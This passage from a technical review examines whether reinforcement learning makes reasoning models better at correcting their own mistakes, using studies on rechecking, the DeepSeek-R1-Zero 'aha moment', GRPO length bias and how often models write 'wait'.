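The large gains are on the AIME, where net correction in the eight finished models averaged only 0.6 points on the 2024 contest and 2.1 points on the 2025 contest. If the 7B model's net correction is similarly small after RL, correction could explain its 13-point gain on AIME 2024 only if rechecking had lowered its score by more than 10 points before RL. That is unlikely. DeepSeek-AI built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from the same pretrained model with traces from the same teacher, and rechecking lowered its score on that contest by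 only 1.2 points.

### Imitating traces with more rechecking

RL changes many things about a model at once. To vary only the amount of rechecking, Kang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which let them choose what the model imitates. They took math problems from MiroMind's fine-tuning data, with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and, for comparison, Qwen3-8B. They kept only traces that reached the correct final answer and stated it more than six times.

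Kang and colleagues then made six versions of the training set, cutting the traces at the first candidate answer in one version, at the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. After each cut, the model that had written the trace wrote the final solution. A trace cut at the first answer contains no rechecks, and one cut at the sixth contains five. They trimmed every version to 28 million tokens and used it to train two models that did not yet write long traces, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before this training, the two models had scored 7.9% and 35.3% on the five benchmarks.

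Training on data with more rechecking made the models more accurate. The table shows the gain in percentage points from training on traces cut at the sixth answer instead of the first, averaged over the two models.

| Traces written by | First-answer accuracy | Net correction | Final accuracy | First answers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.75 | +0.30 | +4.05 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.65 | +1.15 | +3.80 | 70% |

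With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models had learned to recheck. They wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer, but this added only 0.3 points of net correction. Their first answers took about as many tokens as before and were more often right.

The result with DeepSeek-R1's traces is less one-sided, since correction accounted for 30% of the gain. Kang and colleagues report it in an appendix and base their argument on the Qwen3-8B figures. But both MiroMind starting models had imitated DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the DeepSeek-R1 result is at least as relevant here.

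Because the training sets had equal numbers of tokens, they also had different numbers of questions. The set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 questions at roughly 4,100 tokens each, while the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405 at roughly 8,200. The models trained on more rechecking therefore had about half as many problems and first solutions to learn from, yet they got more first answers right. The advantage of rechecking might have been larger if both sets had covered the same number of questions.

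Kang and colleagues hypothesize that imitating rechecks improves first answers because a trace with many rechecks shows the model several ways of solving the same problem, and this variety helps it on new problems. One could test this by comparing training on traces whose rechecks use a new method with training on traces whose rechecks repeat the same calculation, keeping questions and tokens equal.

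Alternatively, the models may have learned to check their work before stating an answer. The number of tokens before the first answer stayed steady, so a large increase in early checking is unlikely, but the models could still have checked at better-chosen places.

Neither explanation applies directly to RL. In the fine-tuning experiment, the models learned from a stronger model's solutions. In an RL run, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can't learn from an approach it would never have tried.

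### Training on examples of successful correction

The cut traces were a poor test of whether a model can learn to repair mistakes, because they contained few mistakes. Kang and colleagues had selected them for repeatedly stating the right answer. In a further experiment, they looked for problems on which Qwen3-8B had written both a corrective trace, in which at least one recheck turned a wrong answer right, and a trace in which every recheck confirmed a right answer. They found about 6,000 and built five training sets from them, using the corrective trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems.

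For each trained model, they measured how often the next candidate answer was right when the current one was wrong. All figures are percentages:

| Corrective traces in training | Llama: next answer right after a wrong one | Llama: final accuracy | Qwen: next answer right after a wrong one | Qwen: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
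| 50 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 43.1 |
| 75 | 5.0 | 25.6 | 4.3 | 44.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 44.1 |

The repair rate stayed between about 4% and 6% regardless of which traces the models had been trained to imitate, and accuracy showed no trend either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had its lowest repair rate after training on corrective traces alone.

These rates are per recheck, so a trace's overall chance of recovering is higher. If each recheck had an independent 5% chance of repairing a wrong answer, four rechecks would repair it about 19% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that has confirmed a mistake once is likely to confirm it again.

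Two features of the experiment could hide a real effect. First, the extractor makes mistakes more often than Qwen3-8B makes corrective rechecks, so a fair number of the "corrective" traces may contain no correction. Second, fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the whole trace, including the wrong answer that precedes the correction.

The experiment is good evidence that adding corrective examples to ordinary fine-tuning does little. It is weaker evidence about RL, which can reward successful corrections over failed ones instead of training the model to imitate both the mistake and its correction.

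### Fewer mistakes left to repair

Net correction stayed almost constant after reinforcement learning, but there were fewer wrong first answers to correct, so the models may still have become better at correction. As an example with invented starting values, suppose the 7B model began with a first-answer accuracy of 60% and a net correction of 2.0 points, and both then changed by the amounts Kang and colleagues measured.

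| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong first answers, per 100 traces | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| Net correction | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Net correction per wrong first answer | 5.0% | 6.5% |

Net correction barely moved, but relative to the number of mistakes available it rose by almost a third.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, give a formula that shows how much net correction should have fallen if the model had not improved. Let *a* be first-answer accuracy, ρ the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs, and δ the share of right first answers that it spoils. Then

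net correction = ρ(1 − *a*) − δ*a* = ρ − (ρ + δ)*a*

If ρ and δ stay fixed, net correction falls as *a* rises, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to change to wrong ones. In the invented example, ρ = 10% and δ = 3.3% would give the initial net correction of 2.0 points. After first-answer accuracy rose to 67.7%, the same rates would give 1.0 point.

A model that still gained 2.1 points from correction would have become better at repairing wrong answers or at leaving right ones alone, and that improvement would add 1.1 points to final accuracy. If the starting model had spoiled no right answers and repaired 5% of its wrong ones, the improvement would add about 0.5 points. Correction may therefore account for more of the gain than the 0.1 points in the first table, but better first answers still account for around 85% or more.

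The effect gets stronger as models improve. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when most first answers are right, even a low rate of spoiling right answers can cancel a much higher rate of repairing wrong ones. For example, at 90% first-answer accuracy, spoiling 2% of the right answers lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, which cancels the gain from repairing 18% of the wrong ones.

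Even the repair rate can mislead, because RL probably removes the easier mistakes first and leaves the trained model with harder ones. If the model repairs the same share of mistakes as before, it has become better at repairing them.

Giving both versions of a model the same mistakes to correct avoids this problem. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports such a test on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The test used 191 partial transcripts that each contained a failed tool call, 91 from the RL-trained model and 100 from its starting model. Each model then continued every transcript by one action. The starting model corrected the failed call in 52 cases (27.2%) and the trained model in 79 (41.4%).

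RL clearly improved correction there. But a failed tool call usually returns an error message, whereas a model working through a mathematics problem gets no such signal that its answer is wrong. The same design would suit the MiroMind models. One could collect wrong first answers from both versions and let each version continue from all of them.

### Corrections inside the first answer

Step-level corrections count towards first-answer accuracy, and reasoning models seem to do much of their checking early. Jiang and colleagues divided Qwen3-8B's traces into successive solutions and compared the first with the last. The last contained 62.5% fewer self-checks. Its checks were also 68.2% less complete, meaning that the model more often abandoned them partway, and scored 82.1% lower on depth, a measure of whether a check reaches the underlying error. Part of the drop in number may come from later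 solutions being shorter.

So part of the 7.7-point rise in first-answer accuracy could come from better self-correction, if RL made the 7B model better at catching its mistakes before it answered. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) found such an improvement in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. They trained it with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested whether it could recover from partial solutions they had corrupted. On 193 pairs of partial solutions, its recovery rate rose from 8.8% before RL to between 42.9% and 52.6% in three training runs.

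The jump is so large partly because Lin, Fang and Yan started with a prompt format that suppresses Qwen3-0.6B's usual long reasoning, which RL then brought back. Average responses grew from 585 tokens to over 2,000 within 40 training steps, and accuracy on problems held back from training rose by 26.4 points. They got about half of that gain without any rewards by shifting the model's weights in a single direction, estimated from its own ungraded responses. They used an RL-trained version only to decide how far to shift the weights.

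The researchers split the weight changes from RL into two parts to separate the revived habit of writing long responses from new learning. The part associated with the habit reproduced 15.7 points of the accuracy gain and nearly all of the added length. Adding the other part raised accuracy by another 8.3 to 11.7 points and improved recovery from corrupted solutions, so the return of long responses doesn't explain all of the improvement in correction. The MiroMind starting models already wrote long traces, so RL probably improved their early correction by much less.

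Evidence from another small model suggests the opposite. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of an RL run. The accuracy of a single sampled solution rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but planted arithmetic mistakes became no easier to detect from the model's internal activity. The two results are compatible, because a model's internal activity may reflect an error that the model doesn't correct, and RL could train it to use a signal that was already there. The accuracy gain in OLMo-2-1B was also small, so there was less improvement of any kind to find.

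*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) generated text from a starting model but substituted the RL-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain from RL. Inserting reflective words by fixed rules did not reproduce the gain. The paper suggests that RL may make a model better at judging when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, part of what looks like a better first attempt is well-timed correction, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the substituted tokens led to a correction.

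### Other models and other tasks

The MiroMind comparison covers two models, one RL recipe and one subject. Both models also had less to learn about correction than most, since they had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and could have learned from its traces whatever RL had taught it about repairing answers. The changes of 0.1 and 0.3 points therefore measure what a further round of RL adds to models that already recheck their answers, not what RL does for a model that has never seen a long trace.

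*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a partial replication with a different starting model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B. GRPO raised its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 55.65% to 56.95%, and Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division by response length, raised it to 58.13%. Lee and colleagues also measured how often AIME traces that contained a wrong intermediate answer ended with a correct one. They report that models trained with either method still had limited ability to fix such answers.

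This agrees with the MiroMind result but adds only modest support. Lee and colleagues measured correction on the AIME, where GRPO raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the 2024 problems and lowered it by 0.7 points on the 2025 ones, so there was hardly any improvement to explain. Their measure also doesn't separate first-answer accuracy from net correction.

In a system that answers questions about videos, the pattern reverses. Lin, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give an initial answer from a limited selection of frames, and then to keep it, look at the same frames again, or retrieve new ones. They measured accuracy before and after RL on three benchmarks:

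| Benchmark | First-answer accuracy (%) | Net correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4 → 60.3 | −0.3 → +0.5 |
| MLVU | 65.9 → 65.9 | −0.4 → +1.9 |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3 → 57.9 | −0.7 → +3.3 |

First answers did not improve, so better correction accounts for the entire gain. The reward helps explain this because it includes a bonus for turning a wrong initial answer into a right final one, even though Lin, Liu and colleagues call the method outcome RL. A trace that starts wrong and ends right therefore gets a higher reward than one that is right throughout.

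The video model could also obtain information that it lacked when it first answered. It corrected 26.6% of its wrong initial answers when it retrieved new frames, but only 6.2% when it looked at the same frames again. A language model rechecking its own algebra is more like the video model looking at the same frames again. New information isn't always necessary, though, since retrying matters much more in a multiplication experiment discussed later.

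The formula for net correction suggests why RL on mathematics would favor first answers. When first-answer accuracy rises by one point and ρ and δ stay fixed, final accuracy rises by 1 − ρ − δ points. If a model repairs 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 3.3% of its right ones, the gain is 0.87 points, so an outcome reward encourages better first answers almost as strongly as rewarding them directly would. If the model can repair 27% of its wrong answers, the gain drops below 0.75 points, because a wrong first answer lowers final accuracy less when the model can often correct it.

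## The word "wait" and the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The belief that reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves comes largely from the *DeepSeek-R1* report. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose during zero-RL, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it used more words that suggest reconsidering. DeepSeek-AI had three experts choose ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The combined count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was rare in early training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

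DeepSeek-AI also printed a passage from an intermediate version of the model and called it an "aha moment". The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* > 1. The model squared the equation twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, and later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had learned "to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone", and the sudden increase in its use of "wait" marked a distinct change in how it reasoned.

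In this passage, the model rechecks its work but doesn't correct anything. Its polynomial is right, and its new attempt begins by repeating the same squaring step. DeepSeek-AI cut the excerpt off before the model reached an answer, so readers can't tell whether rethinking helped.

The word counts are also hard to interpret because, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited, Not Invented*, DeepSeek-AI did not adjust them for length, and a longer solution contains more of every word. On 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's right and wrong answers were both eight times as long as the corresponding answers from its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words could therefore come almost entirely from longer answers.

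The spike in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek-AI doubled the token budget from 32,768 to 65,536, at step 8,200. DeepSeek-AI reports that accuracy and response length both jumped at that step. The larger budget may have contributed to the spike.

### Rechecking before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote passages like the "aha moment" before any RL. Liu and colleagues gave the model the 500 MATH problems in DeepSeek-AI's prompt format. In a solution about Pascal's triangle, the model stopped and wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" and applied a trigonometric identity, and in a third it proposed checking whether it had made an error.

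To count such passages, they searched for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each solution contained reflection. They counted a solution only if both methods found reflection, because each made mistakes. The phrase search wrongly flagged a solution that said "check again" while trying one value after another, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged an ordinary search for a multiple of both 3 and 4. They left "wait" off the phrase list because it gave too many false positives.

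By this rule, nearly all of the pretrained models they tested reflected on some problems. But a problem counted if at least one of its eight solutions contained reflection, so the result shows that the behavior existed before RL, though it may have been rare.

Pretrained models can write about mistakes and sometimes also correct them. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of three OLMo-2 models, using six problem sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each problem came with a solution containing a planted mistake, followed by the word "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered and reached the right answer at least once.

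When the wrong solutions were the model's own, it succeeded at least once in 154 of the 240. One success is an easy standard to meet, but this second test used only problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. When the mistakes were planted, the model recovered more often as pretraining went on, and on most of the problem sets the improvement came mainly from solutions that explicitly acknowledged the mistake.

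Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for the same ability to reflect in a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On its own, the model reflected in about 0.6% of its MATH-500 solutions, using words such as "reconsider". They then took traces from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, cut them just before a "wait", and had the pretrained model continue them. It reflected in 18.6% of these continuations, while the distilled model did so almost every time.

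Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model has a hidden capacity for reflection. Some of the increase in reflection may be imitation, because a pretrained model tends to continue a text in the same style. Even so, outcome RL can reinforce a behavior that appears in a few solutions out of a thousand, provided those solutions receive above-average rewards.

### Whether reflection made DeepSeek-R1-Zero more accurate

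DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its starting model, and Liu and colleagues tested whether its reflective solutions were more accurate. They selected the MATH problems on which at least one of eight solutions contained reflection and sampled 100 solutions to each. They then compared the accuracy of solutions with and without reflection on each problem. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective solutions were no more accurate than the others.

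Comparing solutions to the same problem prevents hard problems from distorting the result. But the model may reflect more in attempts that are already going badly, which would hide a real benefit. A problem on which every solution is right also counts as one where reflection made no difference. The reflective solutions did better on slightly more than half of the problems, so reflection may well have had a small average benefit, but it was not a reliable sign of a right answer. Later studies examine a similar question about traces that change approach.

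### How training can lengthen wrong answers

Growing solutions looked like another sign that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was learning to check its work. But the length division that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO's original formula can lengthen wrong solutions without any such learning. The formula spreads a solution's advantage over its tokens:

push on each token of solution *i* = advantage of solution *i* ÷ length of solution *i*

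For the earlier example of a group with 4 right solutions out of 16, the table shows the push at two lengths.

| Solution | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | +1.7 | +0.0017 |
| Right, long | 10,000 | +1.7 | +0.00017 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −0.6 | −0.0006 |
| Wrong, long | 10,000 | −0.6 | −0.00006 |

A model writes one token at a time, and at each point it either ends the solution or continues. Training discourages each token of the short wrong solution ten times as strongly as each token of the long one, so wrong solutions tend to grow longer over many updates. Among correct solutions, training favors the short one, because it encourages each of its tokens more strongly.

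A careful recheck, a digression and a repeating loop would all dilute the penalty equally.

To test the explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length and by the group's standard deviation. With both methods, solutions initially got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On the test problems, the two methods had similar accuracy, but wrong solutions were much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

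All five open-source programs examined for PPO, an older RL algorithm that many groups use to train language models, also divided by length in this way. One of them was Open-Reasoner-Zero, a well-known attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. So if solutions get longer during training in such reproductions, that is poor evidence that the model has become better at checking its work.

It is less clear that this happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself. The GRPO formula in the *DeepSeek-R1* report contains no division by length. Liu and colleagues also found that wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training. A strong bias towards long wrong answers should have widened that gap. However, those averages leave out solutions that ran out of tokens, which may have been the longest wrong ones.

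### Where "wait" comes from

If zero-RL teaches a model to recheck its work, and "wait" is a sign of rechecking, the word should start to appear in models that did not use it before. Kou and colleagues counted how often nine pretrained models wrote "wait" on MATH-500 before and after training, across 18 zero-RL runs. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

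Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18 runs, the trained model still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. The table shows four of these runs, then two models with a different history.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
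| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4 → 75.8 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on reasoning traces | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Zero-RL from a model that already used "wait" | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B gained 80.6 points and generated "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. But its starting score is misleadingly low because the prompt format did not suit the pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B. Kou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B with the prompts of two other training projects, and it scored 35.8% and 50.4%. Measured from the higher score, the gain is about 41 points.

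The prompt affects other runs too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 16.9% in this study, but Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same model on MATH-500 by giving it only the question and always taking its most likely next token. RL may have raised its accuracy by only a few points above what it could already do with a better prompt. The median gain of 42.9 points therefore overstates how much RL improved reasoning. The finding about "wait" doesn't depend on these cases, though. Another run on Qwen2.5-32B started at a higher score, 50.4%, and rose to 83.8%, with no "wait" in its responses before or after RL.

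Kou and colleagues fixed their counting rule in advance but added a condition after seeing some results. They excluded released models that scored less than half of their published accuracy or ran out of tokens on at least a fifth of their solutions. With these runs included, the count is 22 out of 23 instead of 17 out of 18, so the exclusions did not create the pattern.

The exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its starting model wrote "wait" once in about 434,000 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to introduce a correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." A larger Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, just under the threshold, and the same 4-billion-parameter starting model trained with a different recipe wrote it 0.03 times. Kou and colleagues suggest that the tendency was already latent in the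 starting model, because the Qwen team had added more reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining.

Models pick up "wait" far more reliably through imitation. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from models that didn't use the word, and 13 picked it up, at a median rate of 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The remaining model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, used "but" and "perhaps" instead.

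OLMo-3 has public checkpoints from every stage of training, which show when the model began to write "wait" often. During pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully selected text, including reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. Zero-RL then raised the rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0, and it ended at 12.4.

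This increase depended on the training recipe. In the developers' run, the rate had risen to 1.58 times its initial value by step 400. When Kou and colleagues trained the same starting model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell to 0.81 times its initial value. Their version had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, but other settings may also have differed.

More frequent use of "wait" also doesn't necessarily mean more corrections. OLMo-3 solved one problem both before and after RL, writing "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens before and 36 times in 2,764 tokens after. Before RL, it used the word to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" After RL, it also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

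Kou and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to use the word, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". This brought the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. They then trained the model with GRPO. After 400 steps, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear once in three million tokens.

Almost half of the fine-tuned model's solutions had exceeded the token budget and received no reward, so RL might have removed "wait" just by favoring shorter solutions. When the experiment was repeated with a larger budget, the word disappeared again, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. A comparison model that had learned to open sentences with "Next," reached almost the same accuracy, 66.6%. At least for this model and this recipe, the accuracy gain did not depend on the word "wait".

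All the RL runs used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and DeepSeek-V3-Base is roughly 20 times that size. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may be closer to OLMo-3 or the General-Reasoner exception, where RL increased the use of a word that the starting model could already produce. That would fit both the occasional "wait" that Liu and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3-Base and the later spike in its use.

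### Whether "wait" follows a mistake

A word that becomes more common might also become a better or worse sign of an error. To measure this, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote a revision marker within the next two sentences. The hit rate is the share of faulty versions followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct versions followed by one.

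A model can raise its hit rate just by writing "wait" more often everywhere, so they used two measures from signal detection theory that separate skill from readiness:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity *d*′ is higher when markers more clearly distinguish errors from correct steps. The criterion *c* is lower when the model writes markers more readily.

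Suppose two models each continue 100 faulty and 100 correct versions:

| Invented model | Markers after an error | Markers after correct steps | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 16 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −½ × (0 − 1) = 0.5 |
| B | 84 | 50 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −½ × (1 + 0) = −0.5 |

Model B responds to many more of the errors, but its sensitivity is the same as model A's. It just writes markers more readily.

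In OLMo-3, zero-RL changed both measures. The hit rates for "any marker" below follow from the other figures in the row:

| Marker | Stage | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" only | Before RL | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" only | After RL | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| Any marker | Before RL | about 57 | 34.7 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any marker | After RL | about 78 | 37.8 | 1.09 | −0.24 |

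The model became more inclined to write "wait", and also better at writing it where there was an error. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would become less connected with errors, but the test showed the opposite. This is some evidence that RL made OLMo-3 better at checking its work before it reached an answer, which would raise first-answer accuracy. But the test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it records whether a marker such as "wait" appears, not whether the model fixes the error.

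Even after RL, most uses of "wait" may follow correct steps, because correct steps are much more common than wrong ones. If one step in 20 contained an error, the rates in the table imply that about 87% of these markers would follow correct steps, compared with 89% before RL. The word may therefore be an unreliable sign of doubt, which fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that most rechecks change nothing.

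RL had less effect on OLMo-3 Think, a version that had already learned from reasoning traces through SFT. In the 7-billion-parameter model, *d*′ went from 0.82 to 1.02 and *c* from −0.14 to −0.19. In the 32-billion-parameter model, *d*′ went from 0.97 to 0.86 and *c* from −0.20 to −0.05.

### Human and automated counts of revisions

Because a marker doesn't guarantee a revision, researchers often ask a language model to judge whether a sentence revises earlier work. Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with a panel of ten people with PhD-level training. All of them labeled the same 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken from before RL and from late in the run. A revision meant changing an earlier value, contradicting an earlier statement or restarting a derivation. The figures are the estimated percentages of sentences that revise something:

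| Labeled by | Before RL | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5 | 12.9 |

One of the two automated judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, agreed moderately well with the panel on individual sentences, but it counted far too many revisions in the text from before RL. As a result, it reported a decrease in revisions instead of a large increase. The other judge, gpt-oss-20b, came close to the human figures.

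The human labels suggest that OLMo-3 actually revised its work more often after RL. The sample is small, however, and the 95% interval for the post-RL rate runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. A revision can also replace a correct value with a wrong one.

Unreliable judging also undermined an experiment by Kou and colleagues on how "wait" affects the text that follows. They inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step and had the model continue. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, OLMo-3 appeared to revise the step more often after "Wait," than after "Next," by 6.7 points before RL and 15.3 points after. But when people labeled 40 such continuations, the judge had caught only about a quarter of the revisions they found. An automatic check for changed values also failed, and Kou and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive.

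### Correcting a mistake without saying "wait"

A model can correct itself without a special word such as "wait", for example by writing "this gives 54, which is too large, so the factor must be 5". Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured words rather than the underlying behavior, so the near-absence of "wait" in 17 runs doesn't prove that those models never corrected their work.

They checked whether RL had replaced "wait" with another marker. In their three runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, they looked at sentences that opened with any marker on their list, which included "hmm", "hold on", "actually" and "let me check". After training, at least 99.6% of these sentences opened with "however", so phrases like "hold on" had not replaced "wait". But "however" can itself introduce a correction, and they don't report how often it led to a change. The check therefore rules out a simple substitution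 but not less explicit corrections.

The pretraining experiments suggest that such corrections happen. When *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* left out the "Wait," after the planted mistake, the OLMo-2 models still recovered more often as pretraining progressed, and some of their solutions reached the right answer without mentioning any mistake. Yet Kou and colleagues found that the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, before any fine-tuning, wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. In the planted-mistake tests, adding "Wait, I made a mistake" greatly increased recovery, so an explicit prompt to look for an error helped even though the models could sometimes recover without one.

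Long unannounced rechecks are less likely in the runs where solutions stayed short. After RL removed the planted "Wait,", Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 767 tokens per solution, down from 2,466. That leaves little room to solve a problem and then work through it again, but a solution could still include a quick correction mid-calculation, which takes only a few words.

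## Changes of approach tracked across training checkpoints

Because a model can write "wait" and then continue as before, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for points in the trace where the model switches to a different approach. They did this at regular intervals during RL and asked whether traces with such a switch are more often right.

A change of approach can come before or after the first candidate answer, so the study can't show how much of a gain came from better first answers and how much from net correction. It can put an upper limit on how much visible changes of approach contributed, whether they came before or after that answer.

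### Three models and three tasks

The researchers applied GRPO to three instruction-tuned models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. A cryptic crossword clue combines a definition with wordplay. For example, "Shoe liner at home on fish (6)" gives INSOLE, which is defined by "shoe liner" and built from IN ("at home") and SOLE (a fish). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics only, for about half as long.

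The study tested the model every 50 training steps on 500 MATH-500 problems, 130 crossword clues or 500 puzzles. The model attempted each item eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly it picks its next token. This produced just over a million traces, though the eight attempts at temperature 0 should be nearly identical because the model always picks the most likely token at that setting.

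Training raised accuracy only modestly. On mathematics, the gain was 4.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 for Llama. On crosswords, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 10.0%, or three more clues out of 130. Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, so that task provides little evidence about what makes an answer right.

### The definition of an "aha moment"

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro define an "aha moment" for a problem at a particular checkpoint *k*. It has to meet three conditions:

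1. The model rarely solved the problem at any earlier checkpoint *i*: Pᵢ(right) < δ₁.
2. It rarely changed its approach to the problem at any earlier checkpoint: Pᵢ(change) < δ₂.
3. At checkpoint *k*, traces with a change are right more often than traces in general: Pₖ(right | change) − Pₖ(right) > δ₃.

The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are normally 1/8, and the probabilities are estimated from eight attempts. In several of the printed examples, only one of the eight attempts contained a change, and it was the only correct one. Accuracy with a change was therefore 100%, which is 87.5 points above the overall accuracy of 12.5%. A lucky attempt that happened to include a change would produce the same figures.

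The definition also picks out first appearances. Once a model regularly solves a problem by changing its approach, that problem fails the first two conditions at every later checkpoint, so "aha moments" would be rare even in a model that had learned to correct itself well. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at temperature 0.7, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found them in 0.45% of problem-checkpoint pairs when they allowed no earlier successes or changes of approach, and in 2.80% when they allowed up to two of each in eight attempts.

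Some of the other figures for "aha moments" can't be right. In several settings, the paper reports zero accuracy for qualifying traces, but the third condition requires at least one of them to be correct. The paper may not have applied that condition in those tables. The wider count of all changes of approach is more useful.

### How a judge model labeled the changes

A program first searched each trace for cues such as "wait", "instead", "contradiction" or "doesn't fit", and counted traces with none as having no change. For the rest, GPT-4o received up to 4,096 characters of the reasoning and judged whether the model had really revised its plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. Doubtful cases counted as no change.

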